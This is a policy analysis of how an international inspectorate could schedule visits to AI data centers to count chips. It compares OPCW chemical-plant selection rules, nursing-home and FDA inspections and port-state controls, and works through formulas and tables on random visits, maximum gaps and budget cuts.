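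### What carries over to states

Nursing homes and fish vendors differ from a government deciding whether to hide chips. A home that relaxes after an inspection is probably not planning a violation. It leaves a shift unfilled or puts off hiring, and if caught, it receives a few more citations. The estimates average such small lapses over thousands of homes, so an inspectorate cannot use them to predict how likely one state is to decide to cheat. Random visits save 10 percent more lives in nursing homes, but that does not mean they would reduce treaty violations by 10 percent.

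The problem is probably worse for chips because operators can prepare for an inspection faster. Nursing homes start to improve weeks before an inspection is likely, while an operator that has lent out chips can wait until much closer to the inspection to get them back. The polluters in Zou's study could also act quickly, cutting emissions for a day.

A state can also learn faster than a small firm. In Chile, knowledge of the inspections spread without a central organizer. Gonzalez Lira and Mobarak found hiding and freezing among 4 percent of vendors in uninspected markets within 10 kilometers of inspected ones, and none in markets farther away. A government could collect what every inspected site had learned and pass it to sites that inspectors had not yet visited.

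The effect of penalties on this comparison is harder to judge. Vendors went to some trouble to avoid a fine of only $200. A state caught hiding chips might face sanctions or the end of the agreement, which would deter many governments from cheating whatever the inspection schedule. But a state that still decided to cheat would have much more reason than a fish vendor to study the schedule, and more people to assign to the task.

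The air pollution studies are the closest evidence on how states behave because they involve governments. Local officials seem to have used a public monitoring schedule to their advantage, and in some cities may have switched off monitors at convenient times. But they were breaking or bending domestic rules on ordinary pollution and didn't need to keep a large secret. Most of the monitors that Mu and colleagues tested were also outside the suspicious clusters, so the results don't justify assuming that every government that can cheat does.

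An inspectorate could look for such behavior in its own data. If power use at declared sites regularly fell soon after inspectors left and recovered before they were due back, that would suggest operators were removing chips between visits. Repairs and chip refreshes could cause a similar pattern at one site, but they are unlikely to follow the inspection dates at many sites.

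## How does the chemical weapons inspectorate divide visits between new and repeat sites?

The closest working precedent for inspecting data centers is the Chemical Weapons Convention. Its inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), is responsible for several thousand civilian plants but can visit only a few percent of them each year. Most visits are to plants that inspectors have never seen, and a small share are repeat visits. This approach spreads the burden of inspection across plants and produces new information, but once inspectors have visited a plant, they are much less likely to visit it again.

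### A few percent of the plants each year

Most of the civilian plants are what the convention calls "other chemical production facilities". They make ordinary organic chemicals, and some could also make ingredients for weapons. Schedule 2 plants above a certain size get an initial inspection within a year, but the other chemical production facilities are far more numerous, so OPCW randomly selects which ones to inspect.

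According to OPCW (2025), 80 states had 4,441 of these plants open to inspection at the end of 2024. Inspectors visited 137 that year, or 3 percent. At that rate, they would need 32 years to visit every plant once, even with no repeat visits. The illustration has only five sites for every yearly visit, compared with about 32 plants here.

Inspections of these plants began in April 2000. Sengupta and Hassan's *Optimal Site Selection Strategy for Inspection Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* reports that by the end of 2007 inspectors had visited 521 of more than 4,560 plants, about 11 percent, and had detected no violations.

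Inspectors find mistakes in states' declarations. The OPCW made 200 inspections of civilian plants of all kinds in 2024. In 108 of them, inspectors recommended that the state add information to its declarations, and 11 raised issues that needed further attention. Another three visits went to plants that were not open to inspection and had been selected because of errors in the declarations. A chip inspectorate would probably also spend much of its time correcting its register.

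### How a plant's location affects its chance of a visit

From 2002 to 2007, the OPCW chose which plants to inspect by first drawing a country, with each country equally likely, and then drawing a plant within it. A country's only plant was therefore 500 times as likely to be chosen as a plant in a country with 500.

Since 2008 OPCW has drawn plants directly, with half of each plant's chance depending on geography and half on what OPCW knows about the plant. For the geographic half, a state with n plants gets

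1 + √n / 2

points, which its plants share equally. A state with one plant gets 1.5 points and a state with 500 gets about 12, so on this half the lone plant is now about 62 times as likely to be drawn as one of the 500.

Sengupta and Hassan tested this formula by calculating the expected number of states in which inspectors would detect at least one violation. They counted states rather than violations because one discovery may justify closer inspection of the whole state. In every case they tried, the formula came within 2 percent of the best possible result. But they assumed that a visit is equally likely to expose a violation at any plant in any state. A government that planned a violation could choose a plant that inspectors were unlikely to visit.

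The convention also lets states' proposals influence the selection, but states have not agreed on how this should work. The OPCW therefore still treats its selection method as interim.

### Four pools of plants

OPCW's *Initiative by the Director-General on a Methodology* (2011) set out the present system, which took effect in January 2012. Each year, OPCW takes these steps:

1. It gives every plant a score for its relevance to the convention.
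2. It sorts each state's unvisited plants by score and divides them into thirds. The highest third goes into pool A, the middle third into pool B and the lowest into pool C.
3. It puts all plants that have already had an inspection into pool D and reserves a share of the year's visits for them.
4. It gives 85 percent of the remaining visits to pool A, 10 percent to pool B and 5 percent to pool C, and draws plants from each pool at random.

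The Director-General reviews each pool's share of visits every year. Pool D received 5 percent of visits from 2005 to 2011. Its share had risen to 20 percent by 2015, according to *Data Analytics and the CWC* (Gulay and Forman, 2015). Of that year's 169 inspections, 34 were repeat visits and 135 were first visits. About 115 of the first visits would have gone to pool A, 13 or 14 to pool B and seven to pool C.

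A low score delays a first visit without ruling it out. The OPCW sorts the unvisited plants again every year, so a plant in pool C can move up as inspectors visit the plants above it. Inspectors also make a few visits to pool C, so a state can't be sure they will skip its least relevant plants.

A state's last unvisited plant goes into pool B, whatever its score, and so competes for only 10 percent of first visits. This happens because the OPCW divides each state's unvisited plants into thirds, rounding to the nearest whole number for pool A, up for pool B and down for pool C.

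### How the relevance score works

The score is called A15, and Gulay and Forman give its formula as

A15 = N<sup>1.5</sup> × M × G × P × A.

- N is the number of production units at the site that make the relevant organic chemicals. A site with four units scores eight times as much as a site with one.
- M is 3 if the site makes between 1,000 and 10,000 tonnes a year, and 1 if it makes more or less than that.
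- G is 1, 3 or 7, depending on the type of product.
- P is 7 if any unit makes chemicals containing phosphorus, sulfur or fluorine, and 1 otherwise.
- A is the recency factor. It is the number of years since the last inspection divided by ten, or 1 if there has been no inspection in the past ten years.

A hypothetical site has one unit that makes 5,000 tonnes a year of a chemical containing phosphorus, with a product weight of 3. Without a recent inspection, the site scores 1 × 3 × 3 × 7 × 1 = 63. A year after an inspection, A is 0.1, so the score is 6.3.

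Visits go to relevant plants mainly because of the pools. According to OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023), plants scoring 100 or more made up 22 percent of inspectable plants but 40 percent of the inspections planned for 2022. Within a pool, the score has little effect. Plants scoring below 10 made up 14 percent of pool A that year but 25 percent of the planned inspections there. This is probably because each state's plants are compared only with one another for a place in pool A. A small state whose best plant has a low score still gets that plant into the pool, and the geographic half of the formula then makes the plant more likely to be chosen.

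The share of visits to high-scoring plants has also been lower than the 54 percent OPCW forecast in 2011. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2020) gives 31 percent for 2019 and suggests that inspectors were running out of high-scoring plants they had not yet visited. It recommends improving the calculation so that the score counts for more within each pool.

### What a recent visit does to a plant's chance

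The recency factor cannot affect first visits, because it equals 1 for every plant that inspectors have never seen. It only helps to decide which plants in pool D get the repeat visits. Even there it changes only the technical half of a plant's chance, which depends on the score. The chance that plant j in a given state is picked in one draw is

½ × [P<sub>g</sub> / n + P<sub>t</sub> × (score of plant j / total score of the state's plants)].

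Here n is the number of the state's plants in the pool, P<sub>g</sub> is the state's share of all states' geographic points, and P<sub>t</sub> is its share of all states' technical points. A state's technical points are one plus half the square root of its plants' total score.

Suppose a state has ten plants in pool D, all like the invented site. Inspectors visited one of them last year and the other nine more than ten years ago. Their scores total 9 × 63 + 6.3 = 573.3. The recently visited plant has 1.1 percent of this total, and each of the others has 11 percent. In the geographic half, each of the ten has 10 percent. If the state's geographic and technical shares are equal, the recently visited plant gets 5.5 percent of the state's overall chance and each of the others gets 10.5 percent. The recent visit cut the plant's score by 90 percent, but its chance of another visit is still about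 half that of each other plant.

The reduction is even smaller for a plant that is alone in its state's pool. That plant always has the state's whole technical share, so the recency factor lowers its chance of selection only by shrinking that share. When the plant's score falls from 63 to 6.3, the state's technical points fall from about 5.0 to 2.3, while its geographic points stay at 1.5. If the technical and geographic shares were equal at first, the plant keeps about 73 percent of its former chance. The geographic half already favors lone plants, so inspectors were especially likely to return soon to the same plant in small states.

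### Fewer and later repeat visits

Some states complained about how often inspectors returned to the same plants. In 2019 OPCW changed its method for choosing plants to make quick returns less likely, though still possible. Its annual reports describe the effects of the change but not the new formula, so the worked example applies to the earlier method. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2021) found that the plants chosen for repeat visits in 2020 had, on average, gone significantly longer without an inspection than those chosen in earlier years.

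OPCW also planned fewer repeat visits:

| Year | Inspections in the selection plan | Repeat visits | Repeat share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 169 | 34 | 20% |
| 2020 | 169 | 34 | 20% |
| 2021 | 162 | 27 | 17% |
| 2022 | 162 | 16 | 10% |

Inspectors made far fewer visits than planned in some of these years. Because of the pandemic, they made only 55 of the 169 visits planned for 2020, and the OPCW cut the number budgeted for 2022 to 110.

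Meanwhile, inspectors were running out of new plants to visit in most states. In 2022, 79 states had plants open to inspection, and the OPCW judged that three-quarters of them had few or no unvisited plants left and that another 15 would reach that point within a few years. But four states still had between 50 and 350 unvisited plants in a single pool. The OPCW expects four or five states to have many unvisited plants left after the others have almost none.

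The guidelines that OPCW's Executive Council adopted in 2011 are hard to meet all at once. One gives priority to plants that have never been inspected. Another asks for inspections in at least 50 percent of the states each year, and 60 percent if possible. If most states have no new plants, inspectors can reach that many states only by making repeat visits. The plan for 2020 covered 61 percent of states and the plan for 2022 covered 53 percent, and the cut in repeat visits may be part of the reason for the drop.

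A third guideline limits the gap between inspections in any one state to about eight years, but the guidelines set no such limit for individual plants. A state with 300 plants could meet this guideline with one inspection every eight years, although in practice it would receive many more.

A rule OPCW introduced in 2014 further reduces repeat visits to sites that come under more than one part of the convention. If inspectors have visited such a site under one part, OPCW counts it as already visited when it draws plants under another. This spares operators a second round of visits, but a site can count as visited when inspectors have never examined it under the rules that now apply. A chip inspectorate that recorded visits to each building separately would avoid this problem.

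The 2011 method, with the 2019 changes, still appears to be in use. In 2024, states discussed how well it was working, but OPCW's account of that year's inspections does not mention a replacement. The agenda in OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) does not include one either. This is weak evidence, since OPCW could adjust the method without the council debating it.

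### Why coverage is slowest in the largest states

The convention limits the inspections a state must accept each year to three plus 5 percent of its declared plants, or 20, whichever is lower. This limit covers both Schedule 3 plants, which handle chemicals with large-scale civilian uses, and the other chemical production facilities. No plant can receive more than two inspections a year.

The table shows the minimum time inspectors would need to visit all of a state's plants if they used every permitted visit and never returned to a plant.

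| Declared plants in the state | Most inspections a year | Years needed to visit every plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 20 | 4 | 5 |
| 100 | 8 | 13 |
| 340 | 20 | 17 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 50 |

The annual limit on inspections in a state stops rising at 340 plants. A state with 350 unvisited plants in one of the three roughly equal pools has about 1,050 in total. Under the limit, inspectors would need at least 52 years to visit them all, even if the OPCW had money for more inspections.

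When the draw picks more plants in a state than the limit allows, OPCW moves the extra inspections to other states. In the 2022 plan, the number of plants initially drawn in each state had a correlation of 0.98 with the number the state had declared. The correlation fell to 0.89 after OPCW applied the limits. The geographic formula also favors small states. Asian states had 59 percent of the inspectable plants that year but only 51 percent of the planned inspections.

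Limits like these would be a serious obstacle for AI inspections if most of the data centers were in a few countries. Suppose four countries each had 100 of the 400 sites in the illustration. Each country would have to accept no more than eight visits a year, so the inspectorate could make only 32 of its 80 visits, and a full round would take 13 years instead of five. If 40 countries had ten sites each, the limits would allow 120 visits a year, more than the inspectorate could make. An agreement between a few large states would therefore need a higher percentage and no fixed maximum.

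### Is a visited plant too safe?

The OPCW publishes its selection method, so anyone can work out that a plant's chance of inspection falls after its first visit. How far it falls depends mainly on how many visits go to pool D. Judging from the yearly totals since 2000, inspectors had perhaps visited 2,000 of roughly 4,400 plants by 2022. With 16 repeat visits in that year's plan, a visited plant would have a 0.8 percent chance of another visit that year, or one every 125 years on average. With 146 first visits planned, an unvisited plant would have a chance of about 6 percent.

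There are good reasons to accept this. On every first visit, OPCW learns about a plant it has never seen, and a plant that has passed one inspection has already borne its share of the burden. Chemical plants are also hard to move, so much of what inspectors learned may remain true for years. In 2022, four states still had large numbers of unvisited plants, and each repeat visit in a state that had reached its inspection limit would have taken the place of a first visit.

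Inspectors can detect a violation that begins after their first visit only if they return, and they seldom do. The lack of detected violations therefore does not show that visited plants can safely be left alone. A government that wanted to misuse a civilian plant would have reason to choose one in pool D.

Data centers are a harder case because operators replace the chips, so most of a chip count can be out of date within five years. If inspectors took decades to return to a data center, none of the chips they first counted would still be there.

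An inspectorate could keep the separate pools but give more visits to the sites it has already seen. In the illustration, reserving 5 percent of visits for those sites would leave 76 first visits a year, and inspectors would finish seeing all 400 sites during the sixth year. Reserving 20 percent would leave 64 first visits a year, and they would finish during the seventh. Once inspectors had visited half the sites, the larger reserve would raise each visited site's chance of another visit that year from 2 percent to 8 percent.

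Once inspectors have seen every site, all 80 visits become repeat visits, and the recency factor has more influence. Suppose all 400 sites are in one state and equally relevant, with no limit on visits to that state. Under the formula the OPCW used before 2019, a site's chance of being visited in a given year would, in the long run, be about 13 percent in the first year after a visit, 22 percent in the fifth and 33 percent from the tenth year on. Unlike in a fixed rotation, any site could be inspected again soon after a visit.

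It still would not guarantee a return visit. About 10 percent of the gaps between visits would last ten years or more, compared with 13 percent under independent draws. The factor stops rising after ten years, so a site unvisited for 20 years has no better chance of a visit than one unvisited for ten.

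## Can a schedule guarantee coverage and keep recently visited sites at risk?

A schedule can do both, but with a fixed visit budget, visits spent on one aim leave fewer for the other. The simplest combination gives every site the same chance of a random visit each year, however recent its last visit, and guarantees a visit in a final year if none has happened sooner. A fixed rotation is the case with no random visits, and independent random draws are the case with no final year.

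### The longest gap against the lowest chance

Let h be the random chance of a visit in each year, and let year G after the last visit be the one in which a visit is certain. After k years, a share (1 − h)<sup>k</sup> of sites is still waiting, as long as k is less than G. Adding up these shares from k = 0 to k = G − 1 gives

average gap = (1 − (1 − h)<sup>G</sup>) / h.

In the illustration, 80 visits a year for 400 sites allow an average gap of five years between visits to a site. For each value of h, the table shows how short the longest gap can be under this budget, in whole years.

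| Lowest yearly visit chance (h) | Longest gap (G, years) | Average gap (years) | Visits a year | Share of gaps that reach the final year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5 | 5.0 | 80 | 100% |
| 5% | 6 | 5.3 | 76 | 77% |
| 10% | 7 | 5.2 | 77 | 53% |
| 15% | 9 | 5.1 | 78 | 27% |
| 18% | 12 | 5.0 | 79 | 11% |
| 20% | no limit | 5.0 | 80 | none |

A 10 percent chance of a random visit adds only two years to the longest gap between visits. Above 10 percent, each extra percentage point lengthens that gap by more, and at 20 percent the random visits use up all the available visits, leaving none to guarantee that every site is covered.

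No other rule with the same average and longest gap can give every site a higher minimum yearly chance of a visit. If the chance is at least h in every year, the share of sites still waiting after k years is at most (1 − h)<sup>k</sup>, so the average gap cannot exceed the value given by the formula. A rule that raises the chance in some years must lower it in others to keep the same average gap.

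With h at 10 percent and G at seven years, about 41 of the 77 yearly visits go to sites in their final year, which the state can identify. Each of the other 359 sites has a 10 percent chance of a visit. If the state cheats at ten of them, inspectors have about a 65 percent chance of visiting at least one that year, compared with 90 percent under independent draws and zero from the second year of a shuffled cycle. A state that keeps moving hidden chips to the site inspectors have just left faces a risk of about 41 percent over five years, compared with about 1 percent under a shuffled cycle. This assumes the inspectorate draws each random visit separately and leaves last week's site in the draw.

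US law already sets limits of this kind for nursing homes. Besides the 15-month limit between inspections, it requires a statewide average gap of 12 months or less, according to *Survey and Certification of Long-Term Care Facilities* in the eCFR, an unofficial online edition of the federal regulations. Within those limits, a state could give every home a constant chance of inspection of about 3.3 percent a month, starting right after its last inspection. About 63 percent of gaps would then last until the fifteenth month. The law would therefore allow much less predictable inspections than the ones Gandhi and colleagues observed.

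Rossi, Prestwich and Tarim (2014), in *Statistical Constraints*, used a computer program to find an inspection plan with a constant chance of a visit and a maximum gap between visits. Five inspectors had to visit each of ten units 25 times in a year, with no gap longer than 36 days. The gaps at each unit also had to pass a statistical test of whether they were consistent with a constant chance of a visit, with a target average of five days.

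The program found a plan, but the limit on gaps was about seven times the target average. Fewer than one in a thousand purely random gaps would be that long. The same ratio in the illustration would let a site wait 36 years. The test is also lenient, because with 24 gaps per unit it rejects a plan only if the share of gaps below some length is wrong by roughly 25 percentage points.

### Splitting the visit budget

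An inspectorate might find it easier to run two separate programs. In the illustration, it could use 60 visits a year for a fixed rotation and 20 for random draws from all 400 sites. Every site would then have at least a 5 percent chance of a visit each year, but the rotation would take 6.7 years. Keeping the rotation at five years would require a total of 100 visits a year.

The split is wasteful because inspectors may visit a site at random in March and again in June when its turn comes. They can avoid this by restarting the site's inspection cycle after every visit.

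| Plan | Visits a year | Lowest yearly visit chance | Longest gap (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 in rotation, 20 separate draws | 80 | 5% | 6.7 |
| 80 in rotation, 20 separate draws | 100 | 5% | 5 |
| Random visits restart the clock | 76 | 5% | 6 |
| Random visits restart the clock | 98 | 10% | 5 |

For about 100 visits a year, restarting the time to the next inspection after every visit doubles the lowest chance of a visit without lengthening the longest gap. Port inspectors already work this way under the Paris MoU, an agreement among mostly European maritime authorities. Under its *Selection scheme*, extra inspections count the same as periodic ones, and either one restarts the time to the next inspection.

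A visit should restart a site's inspection cycle only if it includes a count of all the site's chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would limit inspections to the largest clusters, and suggests that inspectors could protect trade secrets by looking only at randomly chosen chips or racks to see whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring. Such short visits could make good random checks, but a site that had only short visits might go decades without anyone counting its chips.

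An attempted visit should not count either. FDA gives every American food plant a "cover-by" date, exactly three or five years after its last inspection. Yet nearly a third of the domestic inspections it has counted toward its targets since 2018 were only attempts, according to GAO's *FDA Food Safety Inspections*. Some plants had closed for good, which is useful to know, but others weren't operating that day.

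The FDA inspects domestic plants unannounced but generally announces foreign inspections, partly to make sure that the plant will be running. In fewer than 2 percent of foreign inspections, inspectors try to inspect the plant but can't. Data centers run around the clock, so inspectors who arrive unannounced are less likely to make a wasted trip.

Advance notice also makes a random visit less likely to discover a violation. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives states at least 120 hours' notice before inspectors reach one of the "other chemical production facilities". With five days' warning, an operator could bring a few hundred chips back from a nearby building, so a 10 percent chance of a visit would mean a much smaller chance of discovering that they had been moved. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspections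 of data centers as possible now, but cites an earlier judgment that the strictest form of AI auditing, which includes short-notice visits, is not yet feasible.

Paying for 20 extra visits should be easier than getting political agreement for them. GAO reports that a foreign food inspection, which lasts two to five days, costs about $38,700 on average. At that price, 20 visits would cost about $774,000 a year, though counting chips in a large data center would probably cost more. OPCW (2025) approved 210 inspections of civilian plants for 2026 and 241 for 2027, and its verification budget rises by about €960,000 between the two years. If the 31 extra inspections accounted for the whole increase, each would cost about €31,000.

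### Quiet periods, random gaps and quick returns

Operators may ask for a quiet period after each visit. If sites in the illustration are exempt for a year and then face a 10 percent yearly chance of a visit, the longest gap can be six years instead of seven, with about 79 visits a year. No operator has to host two visits in quick succession, and inspectors make fewer repeat trips to distant sites. The drawback is that about 79 sites are exempt at any time.

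A quiet period also favors large states. A state with 100 sites always has about 20 that are safe from inspection, where it could move chips, while a state with a single site has a safe place only about a fifth of the time. A quiet period can be best in theory if violations leave lasting traces, but borrowed chips may leave none.

For ships, the Paris MoU allows even longer periods without routine inspections. Inspectors may visit a standard-risk ship from ten months after its last inspection and must visit it once 12 months have passed. The window is five to six months for high-risk ships and 24 to 36 months for low-risk ships. Inspectors can return to any ship sooner if serious or unexpected problems arise. A data center on the same schedule would know that it was safe from routine visits for at least the first two-thirds of the maximum time between inspections.

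The inspectorate could also make the time between visits random. In the illustration, it could draw the gap after each visit from one to nine years, with all nine lengths equally likely. The average gap is still five years, but a site that has not yet been revisited has an 11 percent chance of a visit in the first year, 20 percent in the fifth and 100 percent in the ninth. A constant chance does better because the chance of a visit is at least 15 percent every year, with the same longest gap and two fewer visits.

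Drawing the gaps between visits in advance makes travel cheaper, because the inspectorate can group nearby sites years ahead. It also creates a list of future visits that someone could leak. Anyone who reveals the date of an American nursing home inspection faces a fine of up to $2,000, adjusted for inflation, but a fine that size would do little to deter a government's agents. Operators may also feel unfairly treated if they are visited in successive years while a competitor waits nine years.

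Varying the length of the whole shuffled cycle helps less. If cycles last four, five or six years at random, a site visited in the first year is safe from another visit for at least three more. The state might also guess the length from the pace of visits, since covering the illustration's 400 sites takes 100 visits a year in a four-year cycle and about 67 in a six-year one.

Engineers who program surveillance robots measure unpredictability by the entropy of the return times, which is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to learn when the robot will come back. *Markov Chains with Maximum Return Time Entropy for Robotic Surveillance* (2018) reports that patrols designed to maximize this entropy outperform several others against a rational intruder. For inspections, entropy can be misleading. In the illustration, it is 3.0 bits under a shuffled cycle and only 2.2 under the rule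 with a 10 percent chance and a seven-year limit, but the shuffled cycle can leave a site safe from inspection for four years. An inspectorate should judge a schedule by the lowest chance of inspection a site faces in any year.

Inspectors could also return to a few sites within weeks of leaving them. If one visit in ten in the illustration is followed by a return within two months, a fixed rotation takes 5.5 years instead of five. Quick returns protect against an operator that sends chips away as soon as inspectors leave, and the possibility of a return seems to have kept nursing homes from relaxing after inspections. But an operator that waits two months before moving chips will not be inspected again until its next turn, so quick returns need to be combined with a constant random chance of inspection.

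A return visit adds little travel cost if the team is still in the country, but always choosing the cheapest return visits would put most of the burden on countries whose data centers are close together. Sending a different team costs more but also checks the first team's work. The US government does this for nursing homes, where federal inspectors may repeat a state's inspection within two months.

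### Large sites, small sites and limits for each state

The longest gap between inspections can vary by site. Under the US Clean Air Act, EPA's *State Compliance Monitoring Expectations* sets a national goal of a full evaluation every two years for major polluters and every five years for somewhat smaller ones. For the very largest sites the goal is every three years, perhaps because they take longer to evaluate. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would similarly let its technical body vary verification by how likely a site is to run AI and how sensitive the site is for national security.

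If the illustration has 100 large sites and 300 small ones, inspectors could give each large site a 20 percent chance of a visit each year and a longest gap of three years, which would take 41 visits a year. Giving each small site a 5 percent chance and a longest gap of ten years would take another 37. This arrangement protects against a large diversion from one building and keeps counts more up to date where most of the chips are. But small sites wait up to three years longer than under a single rule, and their yearly chance of a visit is half as high. A state could respond by spreading its violations across small sites. States whose industry is concentrated in large sites would also host more visits for each site they declare.

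Any cap on yearly visits to one state has to leave room for chance. Suppose four states each have 100 of the illustration's sites, and each site has a 10 percent chance of a visit each year and goes no more than seven years without one. Each state would get about 19 visits a year on average, but a cap of 20 would cut off some planned visits in about three years out of ten. A cap of 26 would do so only about once in a century. A state that always got exactly 19 visits would know it was safe for the rest of the year after the last one, so it would be better to let the numbers vary and judge fairness by comparing the states' totals over several years.

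The Paris MoU also divides inspections among its member states. According to the Council of the EU, each state has a "fair share", a number of ship inspections it must carry out each year. A chip inspectorate that borrows staff from its members could divide the travel the same way, as long as no state supplies inspectors for the sites it hosts.

### A schedule for the first six years

The following plan combines these parts for a new agreement. In the illustration, nobody has inspected any of the 400 sites when the agreement begins, and the register grows by 10 percent a year. No sites close. Every visit restarts the clock, and the inspectorate follows five rules:

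1. It visits 80 of the original sites each year, drawn at random from those it has not yet seen.
2. It visits every new site in the year the site joins the register.
3. It gives every site already visited a 10 percent chance of a random repeat visit in each later year.
4. It visits large sites after a chip refresh. If a quarter of the sites are large and each replaces its chips every five years, this applies to 5 percent of visited sites a year.
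5. It visits any site that has gone four years without a visit before the end of the fifth.

For simplicity, the refreshes fall at random and no site gets two visits in the same year. The rows may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Year | First visits, original sites | First visits, new sites | Random repeat visits | Visits after a refresh | Repeat visits at the deadline | Total | Share of register visited by year's end |
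|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 120 | 27% |
| 2 | 80 | 44 | 12 | 6 | 0 | 142 | 50% |
| 3 | 80 | 48 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 165 | 70% |
| 4 | 80 | 53 | 37 | 19 | 0 | 189 | 86% |
| 5 | 80 | 59 | 51 | 25 | 0 | 214 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 64 | 58 | 29 | 63 | 214 | 100% |

By the end of year five, inspectors have visited every site. The longest gap between visits is five years, and every site has at least a 10 percent chance of a visit each year. Visits after a refresh do not raise that minimum, because an operator can avoid them by not declaring the refresh.

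The plan requires about 1,045 visits over six years, while the illustration's original budget provides 480. The 120 first visits in year one alone exceed what that budget allows for that year. Year six would cost about $8.3 million at FDA's price for a foreign inspection. Annual visits do not fall after the first round, because deadline visits replace the first visits to original sites, and they rise to about 240 in year seven.

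### Which promise fails first?

Real inspectorates sometimes make fewer visits than they used to. OPCW inspected civilian plants 241 times a year before the pandemic, according to the Indian delegation's *Biennial Programme and Budget of the OPCW for 2026 and 2027* (2025), which urged a return to that number. The 210 inspections approved for 2026 are 13 percent fewer. Thirty-two OPCW members were also behind on their payments when the budget passed.

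A 13 percent cut in year six of the plan would leave 187 visits instead of 214. The effect depends on which visits the inspectorate protects. In the table, dated visits are those with a due date, namely first visits, visits after a refresh and repeat visits at the deadline.

| Visits available in year 6 | Dated visits protected: lowest yearly chance | Dated visits protected: dated visits missed | Random visits protected: lowest yearly chance | Random visits protected: dated visits missed |
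|---|---|---|---|---|
| 214 | 10% | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 187 | 5% | 0 | 10% | 28 |
| 156 | 0% | 0 | 10% | 58 |
| 120 | 0% | 36 | 10% | 94 |

If its work is cut, the inspectorate will probably drop the random visits first, because a missed deadline is much easier to notice. After a 27 percent cut, it could still report that it had met every deadline, even though recently visited sites were no longer at risk of a random visit. During the pandemic, overdue visits similarly displaced the FDA's inspections of the drug plants with the highest risk scores.

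If a schedule consists only of deadlines, those for less important sites tend to slip the most. GAO found that between fiscal years 2020 and 2021, the share of due inspections that FDA missed rose by about nine percentage points at high-risk food plants, but from 38 percent to nearly 74 percent at the others.

If the 13 percent cut continues and the inspectorate instead keeps every random visit, taking the whole cut from deadline visits, about 28 sites will be overdue at the end of year six and about 54 a year later. The inspectorate could avoid a backlog in the first year by dropping the 29 visits made after a refresh, which would cover that year's shortfall. Dropping them would do the least harm at sites where cameras and monitored entrances already record chips entering and leaving.

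Member states could also make a cut in random visits easier to see. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires a separate item in OPCW's budget for verifying the "other chemical production facilities". A chip agreement could require a separate item for random repeat visits, and require the inspectorate to publish how many it made and how many of those were within a year of the site's previous visit.
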